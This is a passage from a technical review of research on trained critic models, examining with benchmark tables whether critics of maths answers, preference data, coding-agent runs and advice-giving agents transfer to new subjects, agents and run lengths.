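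The gain on TheoremQA was much larger with a different answerer, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The table shows the percentage of its final answers that were correct and the percentage of its original answers that the critic judged correctly.

| Critic | MATH-500: final answers | MATH-500: judging | TheoremQA: final answers | TheoremQA: judging |
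|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.60 | – | 21.63 | – |
| Imitation only | 85.60 | 83.40 | 29.75 | 24.38 |
| CTRL's method | 85.80 | 84.80 | 29.00 | 21.25 |
| Critique-RL | 86.60 | 93.00 | 30.38 | 51.13 |

With Critique-RL, the answerer improved by 8.75 points on TheoremQA although barely half of the critic's verdicts were right. On MATH-500, 93% of the verdicts were right and the answerer improved by only 2 points. These results look contradictory, but the two measures depend on different things. If a share A of the original answers is right, the answerer keeps a share k of those and repairs a share r of the wrong ones, then

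accuracy after revision = A × k + (1 − A) × r.

On TheoremQA, 21.63% of the answers are right initially (A = 0.2163). Keeping 95% of those and repairing one in eight wrong answers raises accuracy to about 30%. A critic can prompt that many repairs even if it misses half of the wrong answers, and its false alarms do little damage because there are few right answers to spoil. On MATH-500, 85% of the answers are right initially, so even an excellent critic can prompt few repairs.

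Critique-RL's judging accuracy of 51% on TheoremQA is below the 78% that a critic would score by rejecting every answer, since 78% of the original answers were wrong. A critic that rejected 52% of the answers at random would also score 51%. On MATH-500, Critique-RL scored 93%, above the 84.6% that a critic would score by approving every answer. Critique-RL had therefore learned to tell right answers from wrong ones in mathematics, but its judging accuracy on TheoremQA gives no evidence that it could still do so there.

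The other two critics seem to have approved nearly everything. A critic that approved every answer would score 84.6% on MATH-500, where most answers are right, and 21.6% on TheoremQA, where most are wrong. Both critics scored within three points of these figures. Xi and colleagues describe the rise in judging accuracy on TheoremQA from 24% to 51% as strong generalization, but it may have happened only because Critique-RL rejected more answers.

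The rise in the answerer's accuracy doesn't show much transfer from the reinforcement learning either. Imitation training alone brought accuracy to 29.75%, and Critique-RL added 0.63 points, which would be five answers on a test of 800 questions, the size that fits the reported percentages. Xi and colleagues did not test an untrained critic on TheoremQA, so the 8.13 points gained with the imitation-trained critic could come from its training, from skill that Qwen2.5-7B already had, or from giving the answerer a second attempt. The last explanation is plausible because this critic seldom objected. The gain also depends heavily on the answerer. With Qwen2.5-72B as the answerer, accuracy started at almost the same level, 21.4%, but rose only to 23.5% with Critique-RL.

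An earlier method, Critic-CoT (2024), also trained a critic without human critiques, by having a model improve on its own output. Xi and colleagues retrained it on their data and tested it on GSM8K with a Qwen2.5-3B model. With Critic-CoT, 70.6% of final answers were correct, compared with 69.1% for plain imitation and 75.9% for Critique-RL. Its judging accuracy was slightly lower than plain imitation's. GSM8K was part of the training data, so these results compare training methods and do not test transfer.

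### A direction for noticing errors

The tests of CTRL and Critique-RL can't separate what training added from what the base model could already do. Another approach is to look inside a single model for a mechanism that detects errors in more than one kind of problem.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic errors in the reasoning of models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. In one GSM8K problem, a woman collects 16 eggs, eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The researchers started the model's reasoning with 3 + 4 = 6. The model concluded that she earns $20, but then gave the right answer, $18, without mentioning the mistake. The DeepSeek models recovered in this way in 55% to 78% of the GSM8K problems.

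Phan and colleagues recorded the models' activations, the numbers that a network computes at each layer, while they wrote these corrected answers. They did the same for ordinary runs in which the reasoning had been right all along. Averaged over 1,000 questions, the difference between the two gives a direction:

v = mean(activations after a planted error − activations after sound reasoning).

Adding a multiple of v to the activations should then make a model more critical, and subtracting it should make the model less critical. This "steering" needs no training, and the unsteered model is an exact control because it has the same base.

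The researchers tested v on ProcessBench, which contains mathematics solutions up to olympiad level, and on BIG-Bench Mistake, which covers several kinds of logical reasoning. The model had to identify the first wrong step or say that there was none. Adding v raised accuracy on flawed ProcessBench solutions by about 5 points for all four models, and raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on BIG-Bench Mistake from 52% to 56%. Subtracting v lowered accuracy on flawed solutions.

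Steering raised F1 overall, although it sometimes led models to reject sound solutions. Those rejections, and the words most closely associated with v, which include "wrongly", "Nope" and "Wait", suggest that v may only make a model more inclined to object. But a model scored on a flawed solution only if it located the error, which objecting more often does not guarantee. Phan and colleagues also found that the activations differed between cases where a model recovered and cases where it did not, although both contained the same kind of corrupted reasoning. This is evidence against v merely marking the presence of corrupted text.

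The results suggest that noticing a wrong sum in a grade-school problem has something in common with finding a wrong step in an olympiad solution. They also show that a direction derived from planted errors can help on other tests, though only by a few points. The direction helped less when models solved new problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Across four models and two years of the contest, accuracy rose by one or two questions out of 30 in three of the eight comparisons and stayed the same in the other five. Phan and colleagues suggest that errors on the AIME reflect missing knowledge more than failed self-checks, and that a direction derived from simple arithmetic can't supply that knowledge. They did not test subjects such as medicine or law.

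### Critiques borrowed from another subject

If critics keep a habit of checking in a new subject but lack knowledge of it, some critiques should be useful outside their own subject and others should not. Wu, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CRITICL* without training a critic. They collected wrong answers from small models and had GPT-4o-mini label each answer's type of failure and write a critique. When a larger model faced a new question, they put up to five of these critiques in its prompt as examples of what to avoid. The method, CritICL, measures whether the content of critiques is useful in another subject, not whether a critic can write good critiques there.

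Wu and colleagues built one collection of critiques from mathematics problems and another from GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in the natural sciences. Each row of the table shows accuracy on one kind of question with each collection.

| Questions | Mathematics critiques | Science critiques | Both mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 59.7 | 58.4 | 59.5 |
| Science | 72.6 | 74.4 | 74.1 |

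The model scored 56.3 on the same mathematics tests when its prompt contained five ordinary worked examples instead of critiques. Mathematics critiques therefore raised the score by 3.4 points and science critiques by 2.1, about three-fifths as much.

Part of that benefit does not depend on which failures the critiques describe. In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues shuffled the failure labels so that the retrieved critiques no longer matched the model's likely mistakes. The average on the two mathematics tests was still 57.3. The science critiques scored 1.1 points higher than this, and the mathematics critiques 2.4 points higher. These differences are small relative to the uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for AMC23, one of the two tests, is more than 4 points either way, which is enough to reverse the order of the two collections.

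Changing which models' failures are critiqued seems to matter about as much as changing the subject. The larger Qwen model averaged 58.1 when the mathematics critiques described the failures of small Llama models instead of small Qwen models, and 58.4 with science critiques.

Wu and colleagues think the shared failures include wrong assumptions, missed constraints and skipped logical steps, while the more specific ones include applying the wrong formula and confusing scientific concepts. This division is an interpretation of the overall scores, since they did not report which type of critique helped with which questions. They could test it by using only critiques of skipped steps in one run and only critiques of misapplied formulas in another. The division is consistent with Phan and colleagues' explanation of the AIME results, and with Luo and colleagues' earlier suggestion that models can't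 correct falsehoods they would also state as true.

### Implications for critics trained by people

None of these experiments directly tests supervised critics, but they suggest that a supervised critic may learn how often to object in its training domain and keep objecting at that rate in a domain where errors are much more or less common. The critics tested on TheoremQA seem to have done this even though an answer key had determined every reward. Training on human critiques would not obviously prevent it, particularly if nearly all the training answers contain a planted flaw, as most of CriticGPT's did.

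The distinction between checking habits and subject knowledge probably applies to supervised critics too, but this is a guess. A critic that learned from programmers to look for unhandled cases might also notice a missing condition in a physics argument, but it is less likely to notice that the argument confuses two physical quantities.

Other parts of the evidence carry over less easily, because human raters reward different things. The contractors who rated CriticGPT's critiques marked them down for fake problems, while CTRL's reward did not penalize a false claim if the revised program worked. Human ratings could therefore teach a critic to be more precise, and this precision may or may not transfer. The tests here could not show whether it does, because they score a verdict, the position of an error or a final answer, and don't check whether the written criticism is true.

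These methods also depend on a known answer. News summaries have no answer key, so when Xi and colleagues tried their method on them, they had to use a reward model's score instead. On a ten-point scale, the trained critic's scores had an average error of 0.98 points relative to the reward model's, compared with 2.77 for the untrained model. But this shows only that the critic learned to predict the reward model on the same kind of text it had trained on. In a new subject, the reward model would have to transfer too, as with CriticGPT.

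Checking critiques against a known final answer also misses some flaws. If a solution contains an unjustified step but still reaches the right number, Critique-RL's first stage gives the critic no reward for calling the solution wrong. In a research paper's proof, an unjustified step could be the most important thing to report. A supervised critic can learn to object to such steps from critiques written by people, but a test that compares only final answers would count its correct objection as a mistake.

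## Human critiques reused as general criteria

The standard behind a critique often applies to other answers, even though the critique itself rarely does. If a critic model could learn those standards, a modest number of human critiques might be enough to train it for many kinds of work, including work where the only other feedback is a label showing which of two answers people preferred. Such labels alone are a poor way to teach criticism, because a model can pick the right answer for the wrong reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared models' critiques with human ones. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same answer as people did, its critique failed to match their main points 26% of the time, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

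### From a critique to a criterion

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) gives an example from HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's collection of human feedback. A user wanted ads for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 and the message that playing in advance relieves stress. GPT-5 split the annotator's critique of two answers into four points: the first answer left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded 100 characters, and the second left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3-mini and o3 both preferred the second answer, as the annotator had. o3 made three of the four points, including the one about length, but o3-mini made none and praised the second answer for a heading that merely claimed the ads were under 100 characters.

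The critique "The first answer exceeds 100 characters" is useful only for judging the ad it was written about, but the standard behind it, checking an answer against every stated limit, applies more widely. For example, a physics problem might describe a 100-litre tank that contains 40 litres of water and a tap that adds 8 litres a minute. If an answer said that the tank would contain 120 litres after ten minutes, a critic that had learned this standard from ads would detect that 120 litres exceeds the tank's capacity.

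The same standard would not catch the error in some physics answers. For example, a question might ask how many seconds a ball dropped from 45 metres takes to land, to one decimal place. An answer that divides 45 by the acceleration of gravity, 9.8, gives 4.6 seconds. It meets every stated condition but is wrong, since the ball lands after about 3.0 seconds. To catch this, a critic needs to know that the distance fallen grows with the square of the time, which no critique of an ad contains. A broader standard, such as "check that the method is right", would cover the case but wouldn't tell the critic what is wrong with this method. Criteria for the behaviour of AI agents or scientific writing involve the same trade-off between breadth and usefulness.

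### How EnGRICH learns criteria

*EnGRICH*, published in October 2026, describes a way to train a critic that reads a question and two answers, discusses their strengths and weaknesses, and picks one. The training set has 60,000 pairs of answers, each labeled with the preferred answer. Only 12,000 of the pairs, all from HelpSteer3, also have a human critique.

Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max turns each human critique into a short list of key points, each a single checkable claim about one of the answers. A second model, the generator, then learns to write these lists from the question and the two answers, without seeing the critique. The key points therefore remain as specific as the remark about 100 characters, but the generator's skill at choosing what to check might generalize.

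A third model, the verifier, compares a critique with the list and labels each key point as matched, missing or incorrect, where "incorrect" means that the critique contradicts it. The generator and verifier together form the MetaCritic. If m key points are matched, u are missing and e are incorrect, the critique's score is

q = 2m/(2m + u + 2e).

The critic gets a reward of 1 + 0.5q, where q is its critique's score, if it picks the preferred answer and 0 if it picks the other. In the ads example, o3's critique would score 6/7, or 0.86, for a reward of 1.43. o3-mini's would get a reward of 1 if it merely omitted the four points. A reward based only on the choice would be the same for both critiques.

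The labels apply to parts of a critique, but the reward is one number for the whole. The individual labels matter when the critic picks the wrong answer in all eight attempts at a pair, which would otherwise give it no training signal. The critic then rewrites one attempt using the key points and labels, without being told which answer people preferred. If the rewrite picks the right answer, it replaces the original attempt, and the critic trains on it as if it were written without help.

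The score is a weak measure of a critic's precision because a false claim lowers it only when the claim contradicts a key point. A spurious finding about something that isn't on the list has no effect. The verifier also assumes the key points are correct, so if the generator writes a false one, the critic scores higher by repeating it.

### Extending the criteria to data with only a preferred answer

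The other 48,000 pairs have no human critiques, so nobody can say directly whether the generator's key points for them are good. EnGRICH uses the preference labels as an indirect test. A good list should give higher scores to critiques that picked the preferred answer than to critiques that picked the other one. The generator's reward is the average, over all such pairs of critiques, of

log σ(q_right − q_wrong),

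where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If a list gives the critique with the right choice 0.8 and the one with the wrong choice 0.3, the reward is −0.47. If the scores are the other way round, it is −0.97. On the HelpSteer3 pairs, key points from the human critique also rank critiques that made the same choice, which gives the generator a finer signal.

On new kinds of data, the generator learns whichever criteria predict the preferred answer. These may be the annotators' standards applied in a new setting, or other regularities that happen to separate the two answers. The paper cautions that this training doesn't guarantee agreement with human judgment when the data change.

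### Seven benchmarks

All seven benchmarks measure how often a model chooses the better answer. One is HelpSteer3's held-out set. The other six cover areas including factual accuracy, mathematics, code, safety, instruction following and creative writing. The table gives the HelpSteer3 score and the average of the other six for two base models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B.

| Training | Qwen: HelpSteer3 | Qwen: other six | Gemma: HelpSteer3 | Gemma: other six |
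|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1 | 61.4 | 71.3 | 61.7 |
| Imitating human critiques | 72.2 | 59.6 | 74.3 | 63.7 |
| Preference labels only | 75.2 | 64.4 | 75.8 | 66.0 |
| Criteria, generator frozen | 77.1 | 64.4 | 77.0 | 65.0 |
| Criteria, generator updated | 77.1 | 67.9 | 77.7 | 69.1 |

The full method (last row) beat the untrained models by 6.3 and 7.2 points on average across all seven benchmarks. It beat models trained on the same pairs with only preference labels by 3.3 and 2.9 points, and it scored higher than both on every benchmark. Training models to imitate the wording of the critiques worked much less well and lowered Qwen's average on the other six benchmarks, though it used only a fifth of the pairs.

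The fourth row, the most informative about transfer, is an ablation in which the generator learned from the human critiques and then stopped learning, while its key points still guided the critic on all 60,000 pairs. On HelpSteer3, the critic kept most or all of its advantage over training with preference labels alone, but it lost that advantage on the other six benchmarks. The criteria learned from human critiques were useful on the kind of data they came from, and became useful on other data only after the generator had learned from preference labels there.

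Applying unadapted criteria may even be slightly harmful. Removing the key points from the 48,000 pairs altogether gave an average over all seven benchmarks of 67.2 for Qwen and 67.4 for Gemma, compared with 66.2 and 66.7 with the frozen generator. The other ablations lowered scores less than freezing the generator did, by about 2 points for removing the score q from the reward and about 1 point for removing the guided rewriting.

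An earlier result seems to conflict with this. Wang, Wang and colleagues reduced each human critique to a single number, its similarity to the critic model's own critique, and trained a model to predict that number on data without human critiques. They report that this predictor worked better when it learned from HelpSteer3 alone than when it also learned from preference labels on other data, averaging 64.8 rather than 63.3. But the seven scores they list for the HelpSteer3-only version average 63.4, so the two versions performed about equally. When the EnGRICH researchers retrained this method on their own data, it scored about the same as training with preference labels only.

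### Domains without human critiques

Neither safety nor creative writing is among HelpSteer3's four categories, though some examples may fall under "general". On the two creative-writing benchmarks, the full method beat training with preference labels alone by 2.4 to 5.1 points. With the frozen generator, the difference ranged from −1.4 to +1.3 points. The 48,000 preference pairs included 6,000 on safety and 6,000 of stories, which came from the same project as one of the two benchmarks. The tests therefore covered only subjects for which the critic had human critiques or preference labels, and left out subjects with neither, such as law.

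Wang, Liu and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison for safety. They trained two versions of each of two Qwen3 models on HelpSteer3, changing only the reward. One version was rewarded for picking the preferred answer, and the other also had to give the annotators' reasons. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can ignore differences in style, rewarding the human reasons added 4.4 and 3.1 points on code but only 1.5 and 0 on safety. Safety scores were already above 91, so they had little room to rise.

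They also measured whether the written reasons transferred, which EnGRICH did only for HelpSteer3. They used rationale consistency, a kind of recall that measures the share of the annotators' points that appear in the model's reasons. To test a different domain, they had a different group of annotators label pairs of creative-writing answers, and kept the 207 pairs on which three annotators agreed.

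| Model | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Rewarded for the choice only | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Rewarded for the choice and human reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

The model trained on human reasons scored 12.1 points higher than the untrained model on HelpSteer3 and 1.4 points higher on creative writing, a transfer ratio of about 0.12. With only 207 test cases, the creative writing gain could easily be chance. Compared with the model rewarded only for its choice, the gains were 16.1 and 8.5 points, a transfer ratio of 0.53. Training on human reasons largely prevented the damage that training on choices alone does to a model's explanations, even in a new domain, but it barely made the model better at explaining creative writing than it was before training.

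### CriticGen and criteria without human critiques

CriticGen, which Du and colleagues published in September 2026, also writes new criteria for each answer, but its training data contains no human critiques. Du and colleagues took questions from five existing datasets, mostly of mathematics and other reasoning problems, and had models of varying strength answer them. GPT-5 wrote the criteria, a score from 0 to 5 on each, a reason, a suggested change and an improved answer. Du and colleagues kept an example only if Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same score as GPT-5, which left about 1.18 million examples for training the scoring model.

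On Feedback Bench, the outside benchmark mentioned earlier, this training raised the correlation with reference scores only from 0.7520 to 0.7556. Du and colleagues give neither the number of test items nor an error estimate. With 1,000 items, a correlation of this size would have a standard error of about 0.014, nearly four times the difference. The comparison is more precise than that because both models scored the same items, but probably not precise enough to distinguish so small a gain from chance. Two other correlation measures rose by 0.009 and 0.015, but they come from the same scores and so add little independent support. Even if the gain is real, it is negligible in practice, because the model goes from explaining 56.6% of the variance in the reference scores to explaining 57.1%.

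Feedback Bench also supplies a scoring guide with every item, so CriticGen's ability to write good criteria outside its training subjects remains untested. The result shows only that training on a million examples of applying criteria to reasoning problems hardly improved the model's scoring under someone else's criteria.

### Models that write and grade the criteria

One objection is that much of what is attributed to human standards comes from language models. Qwen3.7-Max extracted EnGRICH's key points and labelled the verifier's training examples, and GPT-5.5 graded the written critiques. The paper reports no human check of either model's output. The objection applies less to its benchmark results, because several of the benchmarks use human preferences as the reference.

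Wang, Liu and colleagues inspected 93 of the lists that GPT-5 had extracted and found them faithful to the original critiques. The scores hardly changed when they used a different model to match reasons (R² = 0.983), but agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement with people. Wang, Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or flawed. GPT-5 mini's judgments matched their labels 49% of the time when it judged a critique unaided, and 86% of the time when it compared the critique's main points with a human critique. The sample is small, but the large difference suggests that a grading model needs a human critique for comparison, and none exists for new subjects.

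Two raters compared CriticGen's criteria with a fixed checklist on 240 answers, and a third settled disagreements. On a five-point scale, CriticGen's criteria scored 3.97 for relevance and 4.24 for coverage of the likely flaws, compared with 3.33 and 4.03 for the checklist. The raters did not check CriticGen's scores or reasons. Requiring three models to agree doesn't replace that check. It also removed the hardest-to-score answers from both the training and test data, which probably raised the in-domain results.

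The objection also applies to the best evidence that human critiques matter to EnGRICH. The researchers repeated the training with 0, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 human critiques, keeping the same 60,000 preference labels, and results improved as the number of critiques rose. But each added critique came with key points and labels from Qwen3.7-Max, a much stronger model than the ones being trained, and the MetaCritic trained without critiques got none of this data. Some of the improvement may therefore come from Qwen3.7-Max. To measure how much, the researchers could train another MetaCritic on key points that Qwen3.7-Max wrote without seeing any human critique.

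## Critics of long agent runs

An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a web search or a command line, reads the output and decides what to do next. A critic of agents has to judge a run, the record of all these steps, and runs are far longer than the texts most critics are trained on. The answers CriticGPT was trained on averaged under 400 tokens, while a request to OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents, produces a record averaging about 38,000 tokens.

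### Why a run is harder to judge than an answer

Much of a run is tool output, such as logs, tables and error messages. If a run is too long for the judging model, it has to be shortened. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a program that cuts the outputs of the least important steps first, until the run fits a fixed number of characters. Evidence can also be lost by accident. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (2026) examined 60 steps in which an agent called a tool. The text prepared for the judges omitted the call in all 60, and 53 of the steps appeared blank.

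A judge that reads only the request and the final reply misses even more. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted single faults in the runs of a simulated support desk. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged, so the judge's input was identical to that from the fault-free run. The judge still flagged 34% to 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type. This looks like moderate recall, but it flagged the fault-free runs just as often, so it had detected nothing. Mohammadi therefore recommends reporting paired discrimination:

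flag rate on faulty runs − flag rate on the fault-free runs they came from.

Here it is zero. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every fault of these four types and none of 100 fault-free runs.

The support desk follows a script, which makes its runs easier to check than others. *DeFA* (2026) presents a method for finding the step that made a run fail. On one benchmark, the method identified the exact step in 45.8% of runs with 11 to 32 steps, but only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130. It outperformed the comparison methods at every length. Some of the drop occurs because longer runs have more steps to choose from.

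Users may also change their request partway through a run. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, had models judge which of two runs was better. Weak judges often preferred the run that completed the original plan to the one that followed the new request. Judges also tended to reward an agent for retrying a failed call, even if it changed nothing about the call. The best judge averaged 70% accuracy across task types, compared with 50% for guessing.

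Benchmarks avoid some of these problems by checking only the final state, as *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) notes for computer-use agents. Coding benchmarks run hidden tests. In ordinary use there may be no such tests, and it can take a while to find out whether the agent's work was good.

### The OpenHands critic

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained a critic on data from ordinary use of the agent OpenHands. They collected 38,241 conversations between people and the agent and split them into 151,837 segments, each of which starts with a user's message and ends when the agent marks the work as finished.

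They used two later events as outcome labels. The first was whether the project merged the pull request to which the segment contributed. This label is crude, because several conversations can contribute to one pull request and users may repair the agent's code before merging it. The second was code survival:

survival = lines still present in the final merged change ÷ lines committed in the segment.

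If the agent commits 200 lines and 150 remain, survival is 0.75. Only 6% of the segments had a merge label, and 4% had a survival label.

Wang, Chen and colleagues defined 24 rubrics, or features of behaviour, so that the critic could learn from the other segments. Thirteen describe the agent's failings, such as misunderstanding the goal, skipping tests or repeating a failed action at least three times. Nine describe the user's reaction, such as asking the agent to undo its work, and two describe infrastructure faults. OpenAI's o3 labelled every segment without access to the outcome. The critic, based on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, learned to predict the rubrics and the outcome together.

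Critics trained only on 4,238 runs from SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks with automatic tests, did no better than chance at predicting real-world outcomes. Their AUC was 0.48 for merges and 0.45 for survival, each with a standard error of about 0.02.

These critics may still have been able to recognise bad work. The test replaced isolated tasks with conversations, but it also changed the definition of success from code that passes tests to code that users keep. The rubric labels suggest that the definition matters a great deal. On the benchmark SWE-bench, success was 21 points less common when the agent left its work incomplete and 20 points less common when it kept repeating a failed action. In the real-world data, incomplete work made no clear difference, and success was 6 points more common in segments with repeated failed actions than in the others. One explanation is that users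 often finish or repair poor code instead of deleting it.

The table shows what real-world data and rubrics added. The last column gives the success rate when the critic picked one of eight attempts at each SWE-bench task, four by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. It covers the 148 tasks on which some attempts succeeded and others failed.

| Training | AUC for code survival | Best of eight on SWE-bench |
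|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs only | 0.45 | 45.6% |
| With real-world survival labels | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| With rubrics; success = all code survives | 0.69 | 73.8% |
| With rubrics; success = at least half survives | 0.54 | 72.1% |
| With rubrics; predicting the exact fraction | 0.51 | 45.6% |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 57.9% |

Real-world labels improved the AUC most. They only doubled the number of labelled examples, so the amount of data is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The rubrics had a less clear effect, raising the AUC in one version and lowering it in the other two. They also lowered the AUC for merges from 0.64 to 0.58.

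The rubrics helped more with choosing among attempts. Choosing with the best rubric critic solved about 15 more of the 148 tasks than choosing with the critic trained on success alone. Wang, Chen and colleagues argue that training on success alone overfits to one agent model. When choosing among four attempts by the same agent, the success-only critic beat random choice by 7.0 points on Sonnet's runs but fell 8.1 points below it on Opus's. The best rubric critic beat random choice by 3.9 points on Sonnet's runs and 2.6 on Opus's. With only a few thousand yes-or-no labels, a critic can learn to rely on superficial features that happen to accompany success in one model's runs. Training it to predict specific failings in 150,000 segments makes this less likely.

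Rubrics did not always prevent the problem. The critic that predicted the exact fraction of surviving code was slightly better than random on each agent's runs separately, but 12.3 points worse when the runs were mixed. It probably gave higher scores to the agent that succeeded less often.

Wang, Chen and colleagues also tried accepting the first attempt that scored above 0.5. With the best rubric critic, this took 1.35 attempts on average and raised success by 17.7 points. But the same rule raised success by 12.9 points with the benchmark-only critic, which had done worse than chance at choosing among attempts, so these gains are weak evidence that the critics judge attempts well.

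The OpenHands critic outputs scores, not written critiques. A programmer who sees a high score for "insufficient testing" knows what kind of fault to look for, but not where. The critic's rubric labels also came from a language model, o3. The study measured how well the critic reproduced those labels (a mean AUC of 0.78), not whether they were right. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about critics trained on human critiques.

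### Advice on other programming languages

A critic can also write advice while the agent is still working. *Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie et al., 2026) trained small Qwen3 models to do this for coding agents. Every five or ten steps, the critic reads the run so far, checks for 12 types of error and writes a sentence or two of guidance on each one it detects. In one run, the agent's editing command kept duplicating a method. The critic pointed out the repetition and recommended rewriting the code in a different way, which solved the task.

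The critics learned from Claude Opus 4.6's critiques of agent runs on Python tasks. On SWE-bench, which is also in Python, the 8-billion-parameter critic raised the success rates of two Qwen agents by 5.2 and 5.0 points. A control using the same base model raised them by 0.6 and 1.2 points. Part of the difference may come from learning the output format, which the critic followed in 43% of its outputs before training and 86% after.

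The transfer test used 300 tasks in nine other programming languages, with the same agents and the same kind of task. With the critic, success rose by 2.0 points, or six tasks, for each agent, from 9.7% to 11.7% for one and from 1.3% to 3.3% for the other. The test had no same-base control. If the untrained model would have helped as much as it did on Python, training added 1.4 and 0.8 points for the two agents, or between a fifth and a third of its effect on Python.

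The paper's introduction gives gains of 2.6 to 3.6 points on seven languages, larger than those in its table. The same two figures appear in the results of another test, in which a critic trained on one agent's runs helped two other agents with Python tasks, so they may be in the introduction by mistake.

Gandhi and colleagues told the critics not to recommend exact commands or code. When they let Opus recommend them, one agent's success rate rose from 26.8% to 40.6%, but much of the gain came from copying. In 23 of 50 tasks, the agent took more than 30% of the lines in its final code directly from Opus's advice. When a critic can supply code, the agent's success rate therefore measures the critic's programming as well as its criticism.

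### Advice for other agents and tasks

In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) trained critics without a teacher. They stopped an agent partway through a task, had the critic write 16 pieces of advice, and let the agent continue from the same point with each one. A piece of advice earned a reward if the agent then succeeded. The critic and the agent both started as Qwen3-4B, and only the critic was trained.

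The training questions came from MuSiQue, where each answer requires combining several facts. One critic trained on questions that came with 20 passages, and another on questions that required the agent to search Wikipedia. The table shows success rates without a critic, with the untrained critic and with the trained one.

| Agent | Supplied: none | Supplied: untrained | Supplied: trained | Retrieval: none | Retrieval: untrained | Retrieval: trained |
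|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 21.6 | 23.3 | 46.9 | 10.4 | 16.1 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.4 | 34.8 | 41.6 | 19.9 | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6 | 45.3 | 55.9 | 26.7 | 23.7 | 27.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 38.6 | 34.4 | 51.0 | 20.1 | 19.8 | 26.3 |

Testing the trained critic on runs by three new agents measures transfer across agents, since the kind of question stays the same. The critic added 9 to 13 points with supplied passages but only 0.8 to 6 points with retrieval. The smaller gains with retrieval do not necessarily mean worse transfer, because training also helped less with retrieval for the original agent.

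With supplied passages, training the critic improved the original agent's results by 23.6 points over the untrained critic and the other three agents' results by 6.9, 10.6 and 16.6 points, so between 29% and 70% of the benefit carried over. With retrieval, the original agent gained only 5.1 points from the training, which is too little to calculate a reliable ratio.

Polezhaev and colleagues then had the same critics advise Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.8-27B on new tasks, which were web research and customer service for a shop and an airline. The critic trained with retrieval beat the untrained critic in all six combinations of model and task, by an average of 4.8 points, almost as much as it had gained in domain. The critic trained with supplied passages beat the untrained one by an average of only 2.2 points, despite its much larger gain in domain. It also lowered Qwen3.8-27B's success in web research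 from 48.8% with no critic to 44.5%. It may have learned habits that work only when the evidence is sure to be in one of 20 passages. The three test sets had only 20 to 64 tasks each, so the difference between the two trained critics could be partly chance.

### Length with the task held fixed

None of these three studies isolates the effect of length. Polezhaev and colleagues limited the MuSiQue runs to 8,192 tokens. The OpenHands critic read long segments, but it had also trained on long segments. It dropped the beginning of any segment over its 64,000-token limit, which may have removed the user's request from more than a tenth of segments.

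Wang, Hu and colleagues report that judges' accuracy is fairly stable for pairs of runs below 4,000 tokens and drops sharply for pairs above 32,000, where several judges do worse than guessing. But longer runs tend to come from different and harder tasks. The longest single run had fewer than 30,000 tokens, so the longest group probably contained few pairs.

The long-document benchmark from Tang and colleagues allows something close to a same-base comparison, although it contains no agent runs. The critics Skywork-Critic and Selene-Mini were built on Llama-3.1-8B, and their critique training included no long texts. They beat the general Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 18.4 and 11.5 points on a separate benchmark of short texts, and by an average of 9.8 and 11.0 points on texts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The gains on long texts may overstate transfer, because the general model scored 45.5%, below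 chance, and the critics may mainly have learned to give usable answers. The critics themselves scored only 55.3% and 56.5%. The questions also differed between lengths, which may be why Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.9% at 4,000 tokens and 80.9% at 128,000.

Two other designs come closer to holding the task fixed. *BabelJudge* (2026) pads a run with redundant steps, but it measures whether judges prefer the longer run, not whether they can still find an error in it. In *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, judges assess the same step twice, first with the run cut off at that step and then with the whole run. The paper takes the change in how often judges flag faulty steps and subtracts the change for sound steps, so a judge doesn't score better just by flagging more steps in longer texts. However, the rest of the run also shows the step's result and consequences, so the evidence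 changes along with the length.

A cleaner experiment would vary the length of the runs while keeping the tasks the same. Researchers could take runs with a planted fault and their fault-free originals, pad both with harmless steps, such as rereading a file, to 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens, and test a trained critic and its base model at each length. If the critic's lead over its base model in paired discrimination shrank as the padding grew, the cause would be length, not harder tasks. Tang and colleagues already build training data in a similar way. They have a strong model judge answers using only the relevant passages, then add irrelevant passages back.

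## Critics trained on peer reviews and other expert judgements of papers

Peer reviews are the largest collection of human critiques of research. ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, publishes the reviews of its submissions, so researchers can train critics of papers without paying anyone to write critiques. But besides finding flaws, reviewers also summarize the paper, praise it, comment on its novelty and writing, and score it.

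### What a model learns from reviews

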